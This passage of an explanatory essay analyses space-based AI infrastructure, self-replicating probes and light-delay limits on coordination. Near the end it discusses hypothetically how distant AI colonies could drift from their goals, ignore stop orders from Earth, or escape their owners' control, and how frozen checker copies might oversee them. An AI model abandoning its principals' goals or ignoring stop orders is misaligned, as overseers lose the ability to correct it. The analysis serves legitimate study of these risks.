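| 5% of the satellites' mass, to the Moon | 500 tonnes | 95% | about 56 |
| Bare silicon chips for the GPUs and their memory, to the Moon | about 3 tonnes | 99.97% | less than 1 |

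Building the satellites in a lunar factory takes more launches than building them on Earth if the factory imports complete racks. The two options break even at about 91 per cent closure, not counting the launches for the factory itself. This comparison slightly favours Earth, because satellites built on the Moon could go straight into deep space.

The last row assumes about 5 grams of silicon per GPU. Importing unpackaged chips would hardly limit growth near Earth, since 3,000 tonnes would be enough for a terawatt. But factories on the Moon would then have to package the chips and make the circuit boards, connectors, power converters and lasers. SpaceQ's *Scaling its orbital data centre* describes a less ambitious plan, in which solar arrays and radiators come from the Moon and semiconductors initially come from Earth.

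The Moon would be a difficult place to work. Jaret Matthews, whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, told Gerut that the dust is jagged and electrically charged, and jumps onto solar panels. Except at a few high points near the poles, two weeks of darkness follow two weeks of sunlight. A factory there would need a nuclear reactor or enormous batteries, or would have to shut down for half of every month.

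NASA plans to develop power, cargo transport and communications on the Moon between 2029 and 2032, and to make its base livable after that. In November it chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion in delivery contracts. On Earth, SpaceX is building a factory for AI satellites in Bastrop, Texas, and hopes to start production as soon as late 2027.

### Launching from the Moon without rockets

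The easiest part of the lunar plan to justify is the launcher. A mass driver is a long track of electromagnetic coils that accelerates a payload without propellant, and the Moon has no air to slow the payload down. Escaping the Moon takes a speed of 2.38 km per second, so the minimum energy per kilogram is

½ × 2,380² = 2.8 million joules, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours.

Escaping the Earth takes 22 times as much energy as escaping the Moon, which agrees with the factor of about 20 that Matthews gave Gerut. Launching the whole light data centre from the Moon would take 7.9 gigawatt-hours, less than the data centre generates in eight hours. Losses in the launcher might double the energy needed.

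The track's length depends on how much acceleration the satellite can survive. At 3 g, the track would be 96 km long. At 33 g, it would be under 9 km, but the folded panels would have to bear 33 times their weight on Earth. At that acceleration, the launcher would need about 1.5 gigawatts at the end of each run to bring a two-tonne satellite to full speed. Launching a terawatt of such satellites a year would require a launch every six seconds.

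Engineers have built only small mass drivers. Fast Company Middle East reports that the physicists Gerard O'Neill and Henry Kolm made the first prototype in 1976 for $2,000. It reached 33 g and 40 metres per second, a sixtieth of the speed needed to leave the Moon. Researchers at the University of Texas later estimated that a serious launcher would cost $47 million, but it would launch payloads of only 10 kg.

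Cislunar Space's *SpaceX and xAI Propose Lunar Electromagnetic Catapults* (2026) cites a report by the American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank, which estimates that a commercial launcher could be ready by the mid-2030s with enough funding. The council also warns that the launcher could be used for weapons. A launcher built by then would be of little use unless factories beside it were already making satellites.

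## Small self-copying probes as the route to fast expansion

The mass of a data centre would hardly matter if a cargo of a few grams could build one at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the strongest case for this in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens in such an old and large universe. They calculate that people could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach with about as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours.

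### Two assumptions and five steps

Armstrong and Sandberg base their argument on the assumption that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. Because living things copy themselves and think, they take self-copying machines and AI to be achievable. They also assume that machines can take over any task people can perform, including building more machines and factories. They expect such technology "over the next few millennia", so their short construction times start only once it exists.

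The plan then has five steps:

1. Automated factories take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.
2. The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as long rows of magnetic coils, which bring the probes up to speed.
3. The probes coast, with spares in case dust destroys some of them.
4. Each probe brakes with a rocket near its target.
5. The surviving payload, called the replicator, lands on an asteroid or planet and builds a new industry. It can then send probes to the other stars of its galaxy.

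Armstrong and Sandberg put the replicator's mass between 30 grams and 500 tonnes. The upper figure comes from Freitas's 1980 design. They get the lower one by starting from the smallest acorns, which weigh a gram, and allowing 30 grams for a replicator with an AI and manipulator arms.

Storing the AI would take up almost none of that. DNA holds about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, so the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fit in 20 billionths of a gram. Running the model is much harder and now takes about five racks. A replicator could carry the weights unused and start with a simpler control program. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Sandberg suggested that such a program might be enough, because many animals build elaborate structures without much general intelligence.

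### Launching to every reachable galaxy

The table gives the paper's results. The launch times assume that the collectors deliver a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers convert half of that energy into kinetic energy.

| Braking rocket | Speed | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Number of probes | Launch time, 30 g replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
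| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 0.99c | 1 kg | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Probes without a rocket would go to the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would provide most of the braking. The launch times are calculated from energy alone. Finishing the launches in the fusion case within six hours would require launching 70,000 probes every second.

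### Checking the braking rocket

For a fission rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg use an exhaust speed of 0.0397c. The relativistic rocket equation then gives the mass ratio for stopping from 0.5c:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(artanh(0.5) ÷ 0.0397) = e^13.84 = about 1 million.

A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a 31-tonne probe, which the paper rounds up to 35 tonnes. If the probe used a rocket to reach 0.5c as well as to slow down, its launch mass would be about a trillion times the replicator's, or 31 million tonnes, so the plan depends on fixed launchers.

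The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that almost all the energy drives the exhaust straight backwards, which gives an exhaust speed close to the highest that fission allows. The fission fragment rocket that Bailer-Jones describes reaches only 0.017c. With that engine, stopping 30 grams from 0.5c would take a probe of 2 billion tonnes. A 35-tonne probe with the same engine could brake from 0.24c, but it would reach Proxima Centauri in 18 years instead of eight and a half.

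The engine also has to work at a tiny scale. In the paper, the rocket burns its own structure as propellant until only the replicator is left. But a bare sphere of uranium-235 must have a mass of about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction, and the probe would still be moving at 0.29c when it had shrunk to that mass. Reflectors around the fuel would lower that limit. If 50 kg of engine had to remain at the end, each probe would weigh 51,000 tonnes at launch, and launching them all would take a month instead of half an hour.

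Fuel can also decay on the longest trips. The fusion rocket burns deuterium and tritium, and tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years. It decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium, though the reaction is harder to start. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, so a fission probe would lose half its fuel over about 400 million light-years. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury holds about 3 × 10^15 kg of uranium, which is enough for their 30-gram replicators. Sending 500-tonne replicators to every galaxy in the fission case would take more than 40,000 times Mercury's supply, so the 938 years in the table are unrealistic.

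These fuel problems don't affect trips to nearby stars, where the replicator's mass matters most. The next table shows the energy needed to launch a single probe, assuming it brakes with the paper's fission rocket and the launcher is 50 per cent efficient.

| Mass after braking | Launch mass at 0.1c | World energy use for | Launch mass at 0.5c | World energy use for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | 0.38 kg | 17 seconds | 31 tonnes | 1.3 years |
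| 50 kg | 630 kg | 8 hours | 51,000 tonnes | 2,200 years |
| 500 tonnes | 6,300 tonnes | 9 years | 510 million tonnes | 22 million years |

At 0.1c, launching a 30-gram replicator would take as much energy as the reference data centre uses in four days, so it would not require dismantling Mercury first. The 500-tonne upper limit on replicator mass may be too low, because the equipment of one leading chip factory weighs at least 10,000 tonnes. For a replicator of that mass, the figures in the last column of the launch table would be 20 times larger.

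The result is also very sensitive to exhaust speed, because halving it squares the mass ratio. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that the launch would take a billion years with 500-tonne replicators and a fusion reactor that was 45 per cent less efficient. The paper's formula gives about half a billion years if the exhaust speed falls by 45 per cent. Sandberg advised critics to focus on efficiency and payload size.

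### Taking Mercury apart

Mercury receives about 9,000 watts of sunlight per square metre. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels there, and the growth then goes as follows:

1. The panels deliver 3 gigawatts, a third of the sunlight that falls on them.
2. A tenth of this power lifts rock off the planet. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, that is 33 kg a second, or about a million tonnes a year.
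3. Half of the rock is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.9 kg per square metre, about as much as a half-millimetre sheet of iron. A year of mining therefore yields 134 square kilometres of collectors.
4. After five years of processing and transport, these collectors begin to beam power back to Mercury, and the mining speeds up.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the planet would be gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. A simpler calculation, which assumes that lifting a kilogram always takes 9 megajoules, gives 36 years. The next table gives the simpler calculation's results for other processing times.

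| Processing time | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 5 years | 36 years |
| 10 years | 63 years |
| 20 years | 112 years |

If the mining system lifted only a tenth as much rock with the same energy, the work would take 59 years instead of 36. The increase is this small because the swarm grows exponentially.

This calculation treats energy as the only limit on growth, so processing takes five years whether the factories handle a million tonnes a year, as at first, or 2 × 10^20 tonnes, as near the end. Refineries, launchers and robots would therefore have to multiply as fast as the collectors, doubling about every eight and a half months. Growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes 55 doublings. That would take 55 years at the one-year doubling time NASA assumed for its lunar factory, and about 2,900 years at Freitas's doubling time of 52 years.

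Heat is a more basic obstacle, because nine-tenths of the power goes into processing and losses. If all of that became heat on Mercury, the planet would need about 24,000 years to radiate it away, even with its surface at 1,500 K, near the melting point of many rocks. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* examines this stage of the plan critically.

Factories could avoid most of the delay by refining the rock in space. Rock launched at 1,500 K would also carry away about 1.5 megajoules of heat per kilogram, more than the waste heat from a 90 per cent efficient launcher. The swarm could also be much smaller. If it were built from a hundredth of Mercury's mass, the launch would take 25 days instead of six hours.

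### Launchers and dust

A row of coils accelerating a probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need to be 142 million km long to bring it to 0.5c, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Sandberg later preferred lasers. In the interview, he described lines of very thin floating lenses that would keep a beam narrow over long distances. Part of the probe could also fly ahead and shine a laser back at the payload to slow it down.

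While coasting, the probes face dust. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that an unshielded probe can survive an impact as violent as a grenade blast, or 800,000 joules. At 0.99c, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits that hard. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(d × A × ρ),

where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front, and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. With a front of 1 square centimetre, a probe would travel 1,194 million parsecs on average before meeting such a grain. The farthest target is 4,090 million parsecs away, so R is 31, and the paper allows 40. For the slower probes, two per galaxy are enough.

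R grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to about 750 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that this much dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group, the Milky Way's small cluster of galaxies. But by their own formula, a single probe could still travel 119 million parsecs, more than three times the width of the local supercluster.

Dust can be a few million times denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that this would cut the distance a probe could safely travel to about 1,000 parsecs, or 3,260 light-years. Neighbouring stars are a few light-years apart, so probes could cross the galaxy in shorter trips.

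The narrow front is less plausible. A 35-tonne rod of uranium with a front of 1 square centimetre would be 18 km long. The same mass packed into a cylinder 10 metres long would be about half a metre wide. By the paper's dust model, this cylinder would travel only 44 million light-years between galaxies at 0.5c before a dangerous impact, and about 37 light-years inside the Milky Way. About nine in ten such probes would still reach Proxima Centauri, and a shield would improve these odds. Sandberg ranked the number of large grains as the most important question for further research.

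### Do the alternatives fail independently?

Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that their plan needs many technologies to work together, but they argue that it is robust because most steps have alternatives.

| Step | Supported by known physics | Machine nobody can yet design in detail | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar swarm | available sunlight, energy to leave Mercury | a factory that makes all its own parts | mirrors and steam turbines in place of solar panels |
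| Launch | magnetic force, pressure of light | coils stretching over millions of kilometres | lasers |
| Coasting | energy of dust impacts | a heavy probe with a tiny front | shields, more spares |
| Braking | energy released by nuclear reactions | a nuclear engine that still works at a few grams | magnetic sails, lasers |
| Replication | bacteria and seeds | a 30-gram machine that builds an industry from rock | a heavier replicator |

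An alternative helps only if it can succeed when the original fails. If each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a 3 per cent chance. Adding a second, independent option with the same chance to every step raises that to 24 per cent. But if both options for a step need the same missing technology, the plan's chance stays at 3 per cent.

Some of the alternatives do not depend on building with atomic precision, as a 30-gram replicator probably would. Steam turbines do not need a solar-panel factory, and magnetic sails suit heavy craft, which use the most fuel when braking by rocket. But Sandberg's shields, beam-resistant sails and most efficient laser brakes all rely on atomically precise structures.

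The plan's most serious weakness is that the swarm, the launchers and the industry at the destination all require factories with full closure, and it has no substitute for them. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that the hardest part of such plans usually gets one sentence, in which the probe mines local material and builds a copy. Digging up the rock is much easier than concentrating its useful elements on an asteroid, where there is almost no gravity and no water or air.

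Limiting the probes to 0.1c would shorten the row of coils from 142 million km to 4.6 million km, make the braking rocket far lighter, and reduce dust damage. Problems with engines and dust would therefore mainly lead to slower probes, but if closure can't be achieved, there may be no self-copying probes at all.

### How fast later probes could go

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) looks for the highest speed a mature civilisation could use. If it makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them, their speed cannot exceed c × √(1 − f²). With half of the mass in the probes, the limit is still 0.87c, which is high enough that braking and dust usually set lower limits.

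Heavy probes survive dust impacts better than light ones. Sandberg estimates that a probe can survive an impact that releases up to about 66 megajoules per kilogram of probe, roughly the energy needed to break all the bonds in a kilogram of diamond. A bare 30-gram replicator could survive hitting a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram only below 0.13c. A 35-tonne probe that still carries its braking fuel has far more mass to absorb the impact. Gas is a weaker limit. At 0.87c, it would heat the front of a probe with about 46 kilowatts per square metre, which a thick shield could handle.

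Gathering resources nearby before launching far can also save time. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes to a target 200 light-years away at 0.83c, and they arrive after 240 years. A rival with the other 20 per cent could reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. But if it first settled nearby systems and used their resources for a faster launch, it could arrive after 214 years.

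Waiting for a better engine can help in the same way. A probe to Proxima Centauri takes 21 years less at 0.2c than at 0.1c, so its owner could wait up to 21 years for the faster engine and the probe would arrive no later.

### Copying errors over many generations

A probe that builds other probes may also pass on its defects. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares this with a problem in living cells. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, including those needed for new ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation of ribosomes works worse than the last until the cell fails, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a certain accuracy, the error rate levels off and copying can continue indefinitely.

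Kowald's simple model assumes that a probe's ability to function, S, falls by 5 per cent with each copy:

S = 0.95^n after n generations.

Building a copy takes 500 years at first, takes longer as S falls, and becomes impossible when S falls to 10 per cent. If probes travel at 0.01c between stars 5 light-years apart, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The expansion stops after 45 generations, at 225 light-years.

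With an assumed loss of 1 per cent per copy, the limit would be about 1,150 light-years, and with 0.1 per cent it would be 11,500. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the catastrophe, but argues that they would have no reason to, because greater accuracy makes copying slower and beings who live for a few thousand years at most gain little from distant stars. This argument is weaker for AI systems, which need not have a fixed lifespan.

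Copying errors would also matter less in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, because each system sends probes directly to a huge number of targets, and two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. Even if each copy lost 5 per cent of its function, the third generation would retain 86 per cent of the original's.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, proposes error-correcting codes for the instructions, a limit on the number of generations, and precise measurement and calibration of the parts. Calibration addresses Kowald's concern most directly, because the errors he describes build up in the machinery even if the software remains perfect. Probes could calibrate their measuring tools against the wavelength of light from a particular atom, which is the same around every star, instead of copying the tools of the probes that built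 them. Nobody has tested whether this would keep a whole factory accurate.

Engineers already know how to protect a probe's instructions from copying errors. A 256-bit checksum, a short number calculated from a file, would miss a random error only about once in 10^77 cases. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, compares the risk with cancer. Filling the galaxy takes about 10^11 copies, while a human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. The comparison is loose because dividing a cell and building a factory can fail in very different ways.

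AI systems that write their own successors copy themselves less reliably than ordinary file copying would. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) followed small models that each write out the program for the next one. In three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error was fatal. The researchers then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. One harmless error in these comments passed to all 20 children and all 20 grandchildren examined. Harmless errors can therefore accumulate as offspring inherit them, whereas fatal errors only reduce the number of offspring.

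A more troubling error would produce mutant probes that use the originals as raw material. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) model this in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* by adapting equations that biologists use for predators and prey. In their model, the originals die out, but the mutants can also use asteroids and other raw materials, so the total number of probes still grows exponentially. In the paper's main example, the mutant population eventually grows at three-quarters of the original rate.

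This model leaves out distance. Wiley argues that mutants could not catch the leading probes, which spread outwards at full speed and stop only to make copies. In both accounts the expansion continues, though the owners may lose control of some or all of the probes.

### Travel time after the first decades

If all of this worked, building the solar swarm would take years to decades from the start of the first fully self-copying factory. Probes would then take 8.5 years to reach Proxima Centauri at 0.5c, 5.3 years at 0.8c, or 4.3 years at 0.99c. Building a comparable industry there would take decades more.

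Over longer distances, probes spend nearly all the time travelling. The far side of the Milky Way is about 75,000 light-years away, or 150,000 years at 0.5c. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives about 650,000 years for probes to spread throughout the galaxy at 0.1c. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so even a probe at 0.99c would take about 2.5 million years to reach it.

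## Making joint decisions across light-minutes and light-years

A message from a probe that had settled the far side of the Milky Way would take 75,000 years to reach Earth. Messages between data centres on Earth and Mars would take only minutes, but that delay would still slow any decision they had to make together.

### Two sites and one fact

Suppose Earth and Mars share one spare cargo of chips, and each planet keeps a copy of the record showing who has reserved it. Earth reserves the cargo at noon, and at 12:05 a program on Mars has to determine whether it is still free. If a signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, nothing on Mars can reflect the reservation yet. The program can answer at once and risk being wrong, or it can wait. A faster computer or a better protocol would not help, because the answer can depend only on information that has reached Mars. Quantum entanglement would not help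 either, because measuring one particle of an entangled pair doesn't change the statistics of measurements on the other.

Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* uses the same reasoning to prove a limit that the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. The limit applies to services that keep copies of data on several servers. Such a service is consistent if it responds as though there were only one copy, and available if every request eventually gets a response. In a network that can lose messages, no such service can guarantee both. When the link to Mars fails, the cargo system must either stop taking reservations on one side or risk a double booking.

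Under the CAP theorem, a service counts as available even if it responds a century later. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, finds this definition too loose to be useful and asks instead how long each operation must wait, given the delay between sites. The table applies his summary of the known limits to two pairs of sites.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What has to wait | Earth–Mars | Earth–Proxima |
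|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | every site always sees the latest value | usually both reading and changing data | minutes | years |
| Sequential consistency | every site sees changes in the same order, perhaps late | reading or changing data, for at least one delay in total | 3–22 minutes | 4.25 years |
| Causal consistency | no site sees an effect before its cause | nothing | no wait | no wait |

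Unlike delays on the internet, delays between planets are predictable. If Earth and Mars keep their clocks in step, Earth can announce a change that takes effect on both planets at the same moment, 25 minutes later, and nobody has to wait to read the record. But the change still has to wait for the signal, and the method fails if the announcement gets lost. A change shared with Proxima Centauri would need at least 4.25 years' notice.

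Mason (2026), in *Legible Consensus*, simulated agreement among ten computers: five on Earth, one in low orbit, one on the Moon and three on Mars. The computers used a version of Paxos, a standard method that lets servers agree on one value even if some crash. A computer proposing a decision first contacts at least one computer at its own location and one at every location closer to Earth, to find out whether a decision already exists. All five computers on Earth must then accept the new value. A decision that started on the Moon took two round trips, or 5.1 seconds. Two round trips from Mars would take 12 to 89 minutes.

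When the simulation cut the link to Mars, as the Sun does for about two weeks every 26 months, only Mars lost the ability to make global decisions. Its three computers could still settle local matters by majority. The other three locations could keep making global decisions because the protocol doesn't require a reply from every location, which also lets Earth decide quickly without waiting for Mars's reply.

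Agreement takes longer if the group must tolerate failures. According to Gilbert and Lynch, servers in a network with known delays need f + 1 rounds of messages to agree despite up to f crashes. Colonies 4.25 light-years apart would need three rounds, or nearly 13 years, to tolerate two failures.

Designers can avoid most of these waits by dividing up the decisions. Bitcoin, for example, adds a block of payments to its shared ledger about every ten minutes, so a miner on Mars would often be working from an outdated ledger. *Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping* (2025) concludes that synchronised mining is impractical, but that people on Mars could pay each other locally and settle with Earth later. Gilbert and Lynch describe the same approach in general terms, in which each part of a large system makes its own trade-off. The owners of the spare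 chips could assign them to Mars in advance, so that people there would not have to request them.

### Sandberg's Jupiter brains

Delay also limits how large a single computer can grow while still working as a unit. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, examines "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger. He measures delay with the ratio

S = length ÷ (signal speed × time per processing cycle),

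which is the number of cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and its neurons have a cycle of about a millisecond, so S is about 1. The brain as a whole takes a few tenths of a second to act. Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind with light-speed connections could extend about 30,000 km before delays slowed it down. That is more than twice the width of the Earth, but less than a tenth of the distance to the Moon.

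Packing the parts closely shortens the delays but traps heat, because a larger ball produces heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surface. Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the largest radius for a ball that cools by radiation alone:

R = 3 × σ × T⁴ ÷ P,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T the surface temperature and P the heat produced per cubic metre. Today's AI racks produce about 83 kilowatts per cubic metre. At 340 K, a solid ball of such hardware could be only about 5 cm wide.

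Separate radiators allow a larger computer, but the cooling pipes take up space and lengthen the connections. Running the computer more slowly also allows it to be larger. In one design in the blog post, running at 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold and raises the maximum radius from 470 metres to 470 km. Gravity also limits the size, since a solid diamond ball would begin to crush itself at a radius of about 9,800 km.

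Sandberg's 1999 paper sketches three designs that deal with these limits in different ways.

| Design | Structure | Typical delay | S | Storage, bits | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | diamond-like ball, radius 9,000 km, at 4 K | 0.03 seconds | 4 × 10^10 | 10^47 | 10^49 |
| Uranos | swarm around a Sun-like star, at the Earth's distance | 11 minutes | 7 × 10^14 | 10^52 | 10^51 |
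| Chronos | ball of quark matter, radius 100 km | 0.0003 seconds | 3 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^61 | 10^85 |

Zeus weighs more than the Earth, but at 4 K it can radiate only 10 gigawatts, as much power as ten reference data centres use. It would therefore have to use reversible computing, which produces very little heat because it avoids erasing information. Its processors form a layer 1.35 km thick, and connections fill nearly all of the interior. Uranos can erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second because it has a star's power and a huge surface for radiating heat, but an average message takes 11 minutes to cross the swarm.

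Chronos is impossible under known physics. Its core has a mass of 5 × 10^35 kg, which by the paper's formula forms a black hole about 740,000 km in radius. Sandberg relies on rotation to keep the ball from collapsing, but rotation could at most halve the black hole's radius.

The high values of S mean that distant parts of these machines could not stay synchronized. Sandberg still thinks each machine could house a single mind if it had enough layers. In the human brain, fast local circuits handle most perception and movement, and slower processes intervene when necessary. A planet-sized mind could add further layers, the highest of which would set general aims and rarely intervene.

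### A mind that thinks faster

AI systems may think much faster than people. During a 20-minute delay, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human could do as much thinking as a human does in 20,000 minutes, or about two weeks. The table gives one-way delays in subjective time, measured this way.

| Signal path | Actual delay | 1,000 times human speed | 1 million times | 1 billion times |
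|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | about 1 minute | 19 hours | 2 years |
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days | 41 years |
| Earth to Mars, typical | 20 minutes | 2 weeks | 38 years | 38,000 years |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 4.25 years | 4,250 years | 4.25 million years | 4.25 billion years |

The LessWrong post *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* argues from such figures that fast minds will stay close together. It starts from human history, when messages took months to cross a continent and groups developed new ideas faster than they could share them, so languages and cultures split apart. Telephones and the internet have since made cultures more alike. At a million times human speed, a message round the Earth would again be as slow, relative to thought, as a letter before the telegraph. At a billion times, the world would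 return to the conditions of prehistory. The post concludes that global governments, markets and singletons (single agents or authorities that control all the most important decisions) would be "unlikely or impossible" at such speeds.

The post next makes an economic argument that fast minds could gain more computing power by making their hardware smaller and faster than by waiting for returns from a distant colony, and that every increase in speed makes the wait seem less worthwhile. It therefore predicts that civilisations will grow "inwards, not outwards".

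In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson estimates how compact a civilisation of uploaded minds might be. He allows two subjective seconds for a question and its answer, which limits a community running at a million times human speed to 300 metres across. About 28 million minds, each in a 10 cm cube, would fit on the surface of a sphere that wide. They would use 540 gigawatts, so Henson puts them in the deep ocean, where cold water could carry off the heat. Each tenfold increase in speed would cut the maximum population a hundredfold.

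Henson doubts that a single political community could hold together if a reply took two thousand subjective years, his figure for a signal's round trip to the far side of the Earth's orbit. That figure is much too high. Light covers the round trip of about 600 million km in 33 minutes, or 63 subjective years for a mind running at a million times human speed. His figure of 20 million subjective years for a round trip to a spacecraft 10 light-years away is correct.

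John Smart, a futurist, takes the idea further in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", ever smaller and denser forms of computing, and end up in something like a black hole. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he speculates that black holes might also connect these civilisations with one another instantly. Smart presents this as a possible reason nobody has detected aliens.

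### Why some fast minds might leave anyway

A long subjective wait is a problem only for a mind that has to sit through it. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that an AI could pause, slow down or work on something else until the reply came. A fast mind might also expect to exist for a very long time, which could make even a distant benefit worth having.

The economic argument is stronger, since better chips on Earth currently give a quicker return than a probe. But that argument holds only while chips keep improving. Once hardware nears its physical limits, a mind that wants more computing power needs more material and energy, most of which are beyond Earth.

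Even if nearly everyone preferred to stay, a single expanding group would be enough to start the spread. If a thousand independent groups each had a 1 per cent chance of launching self-copying probes, the chance that none did would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. That chance would be much higher if the groups all thought alike, or if one authority could stop the rest. However, the LessWrong post predicts that fast minds will diverge and that no such authority will exist, which undermines its conclusion that societies would all stay at home.

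Smart's hypothesis avoids this objection only by claiming that practically every civilisation undergoes transcension. He bases this on an analogy with biological development, in which nearly all embryos of a species follow the same path, and describes civilisations that stay in ordinary space as rare "developmental failures". But no one has observed a civilisation undergo transcension, so the claim lacks the kind of evidence biologists get from comparing many embryos. Even one such failure could also fill a galaxy if it built probes. Smart predicts that a civilisation's stray radio signals will reliably cease as it matures, but astronomers would have to find such signals before they could test this.

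Speed may also vary within a civilisation. In his blog post, Sandberg applies the idea of layers to a whole society to answer the claim that fast minds would lose interest in the outside world. Individual members might see the universe as frozen, but the society as a whole could act slowly enough for the pace of outside events to be convenient.

### Keeping distant copies to one purpose

Copies of an AI can coordinate to some extent without messages. Two identical programs with the same inputs produce the same output, so copies that leave Earth with the same goals can often predict what the others will do. Before departure, they could also agree that each will claim only the stars nearest to it, or that all will change a policy on a certain date. But such a plan can cover only events that they foresaw and that each copy can observe for itself, so it doesn't let them respond together to a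 new discovery at one site.

Copies with identical goals may also come into conflict. If each wants to increase its own resources, they become rivals as soon as they separate. Philosophers call such goals indexical because their meaning depends on who holds them, so even a perfect copy of one gives the new system a different aim from the original's. If each copy instead wants the galaxy to contain as many computers as possible, it hardly matters which of them gets a particular star.

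Checksums make errors in copying the goals very unlikely, so learning is a more probable cause of drift. In the low-communication training methods described earlier, copies of a model diverge after only a few hundred steps of separate training. A colony at another star would learn from different events for years. Its owners could freeze its weights to prevent drift, but the colony would then be worse at handling surprises, and a new star system would probably have many.

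One compromise is to let most of the colony's systems learn while a few frozen copies of the original check important decisions. If three checkers vote and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the majority is wrong in about 0.03 per cent of cases. However, the copies would share any flaw in the original's goals, so all three would approve the mistakes it caused. Checkers with different designs would be less likely to share a flaw, but would also disagree more often about harmless matters.

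Owners at home could do little if these safeguards failed. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg 2018) describes how people lose control of a process when it runs much faster than they can respond. The paper is mainly about fast computers and slow human institutions, but distance has a similar effect. If a colony at Proxima Centauri abandoned its original goals, Earth would learn of it 4.25 years later. An order to stop would arrive 8.5 years after the change, and the colony could ignore it. Probes sent at 0.1c to enforce the order would arrive about 47 years after the change.

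That delay matters more the faster the colony grows. In 47 years, an industry that doubled every year, as NASA's 1980 lunar study assumed, could grow more than 100-trillion-fold if it had enough material. With the 52-year doubling time in Freitas's probe design, it would still be less than twice its original size.

Colonies might also diverge from one another. Tim Freeman, replying to Henson's essay, accepts that a fast civilisation could organise itself only over short distances, but argues that it could still spread as long as each community produced more than one new community that did the same. The result would be a universe full of computers divided into "squabbling fiefdoms".

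### How large a single agent can be

An agent that has to consult a site before it acts can extend no farther than

distance = c × time available for the decision ÷ 2,

because the question and the answer both have to travel. The table gives this distance for different decisions.

| Time available | Farthest site it can consult | What lies within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | low Earth orbit |
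| 3 seconds | 450,000 km | the Moon |
| 1 hour | 540 million km | Mars, wherever it is in its orbit |
| 1 day | 13 billion km | all the planets |
| 10 years | 5 light-years | Proxima Centauri |

Light delay therefore limits how large a system can be and still make joint decisions, and the limit depends on the kind of decision. The LessWrong post's argument against singletons is strong where rivals act as fast as they think. In a contest between minds a million times faster than humans, a ruler on the other side of the planet would be nearly a subjective day behind.

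Factories, rockets and planets don't speed up when minds do, so a ruling agent could leave urgent decisions to local systems and make the slower ones itself. It could spend ten years choosing the next star to settle if the journey there takes 50. Human governments have worked this way. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, and for much of that time a letter from Manila could take two years or more to get a reply. But the governors in Manila depended on Spain for money and soldiers, whereas a colony that could make everything it needed would have less reason to obey.

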